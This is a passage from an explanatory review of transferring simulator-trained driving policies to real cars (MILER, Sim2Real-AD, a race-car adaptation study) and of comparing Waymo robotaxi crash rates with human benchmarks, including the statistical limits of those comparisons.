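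Full-size cars need extra measures to deal with the difference in behaviour between simulated and real vehicles. To handle this, Steinecker and colleagues run a simulated car alongside the real one. The policy controls the simulated car, and ordinary steering and speed controllers make the real car follow about a tenth of a second behind. If the real car falls too far back, the simulated one waits. Their car drove a 1.9 km test route at up to about 40 km/h, following a path and speeds that a person had recorded earlier.

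*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles and real sensors. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produce an overhead map of drivable ground, grass and obstacles. The simulator uses the same kind of map, so the policy never has to interpret a photograph.

As in CaRL, the reward is mainly for progress along the route. It adds penalties for rough control and for driving too fast near obstacles or on grass, and a bonus for stopping at the goal. The penalties start low and rise over the first 2% of training, so that the car doesn't learn to stand still. This resembles the gradual increase that Knox and colleagues proposed, but the final penalties are still design choices that aren't linked to human crash rates.

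After training for a billion simulated steps, the policy drove two different vehicles for a total of 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. One vehicle ended its last lap early, in rain and fading light, because the sensors made a gap look too narrow. When the researchers sent the policy's commands straight to this vehicle, without the simulated car in between, the vehicle failed to get round the first bend.

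There was no other moving traffic, and no human driver was scored for comparison. The policy never learned to swing out before a hairpin the way people do. Even if the 17.3 km of driving were counted as crash-free, it would show with 95% confidence only that the vehicles crash less than once every 5.8 km.

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in CARLA and tested it in a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, with a little traffic. One program converted the view from a single front camera into the overhead map the policy had used in CARLA, and another converted the policy's actions into commands for the van. Calibration took about 30 minutes, and the policy had no real-world training. The van followed another car, avoided obstacles and stopped at a stop sign. Huang and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right given that it covers only three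 kinds of situation.

Another approach is to continue training with data from the real car. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a full-size race car on an oval track whose policy started from simulated driving and 11 minutes of real driving. The policy failed less often as the researchers added more real data.

### Comparing driverless cars with people

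The best evidence for comparing crashes on public roads comes from robotaxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It counts only the distance driven with nobody at the wheel, about 91 million km. Waymo researchers led the study, and the fleet has driven much farther since.

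A comparison like this has to match several things:

- **Roads.** The human crash rates come from the same areas and leave out motorways, where the taxis did not yet carry passengers without a driver.
- **Definitions.** Waymo has to report even light contacts, while human drivers often report nothing. The study therefore compares outcomes that both sets of records cover, such as a reported injury or an inflated airbag, and adjusts for human injury crashes that never reach the police.
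- **Units.** Both rates count crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes.
- **Severity.** Minor and serious crashes need separate rates, because a car could have fewer of one and more of the other.

The taxis had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected at the human rate. They had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but these are so rare that the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%. At the national rate of one fatal crash per 146 million km, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 91 million km, so the study can't establish whether the taxis have a lower rate of fatal crashes.

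Waymo's crash figures are much stronger evidence about safety among real people than any simulated score, but they reflect its whole system. The taxis combine cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps, and staff can advise a car remotely in unclear situations. Waymo develops its driving software using recorded human driving and real-world testing as well as simulation. The figures therefore don't show what training by reward in a simulator achieves on its own. To find that out, someone would have to run the same cars with and without that training, over enough distance to compare their crash rates.
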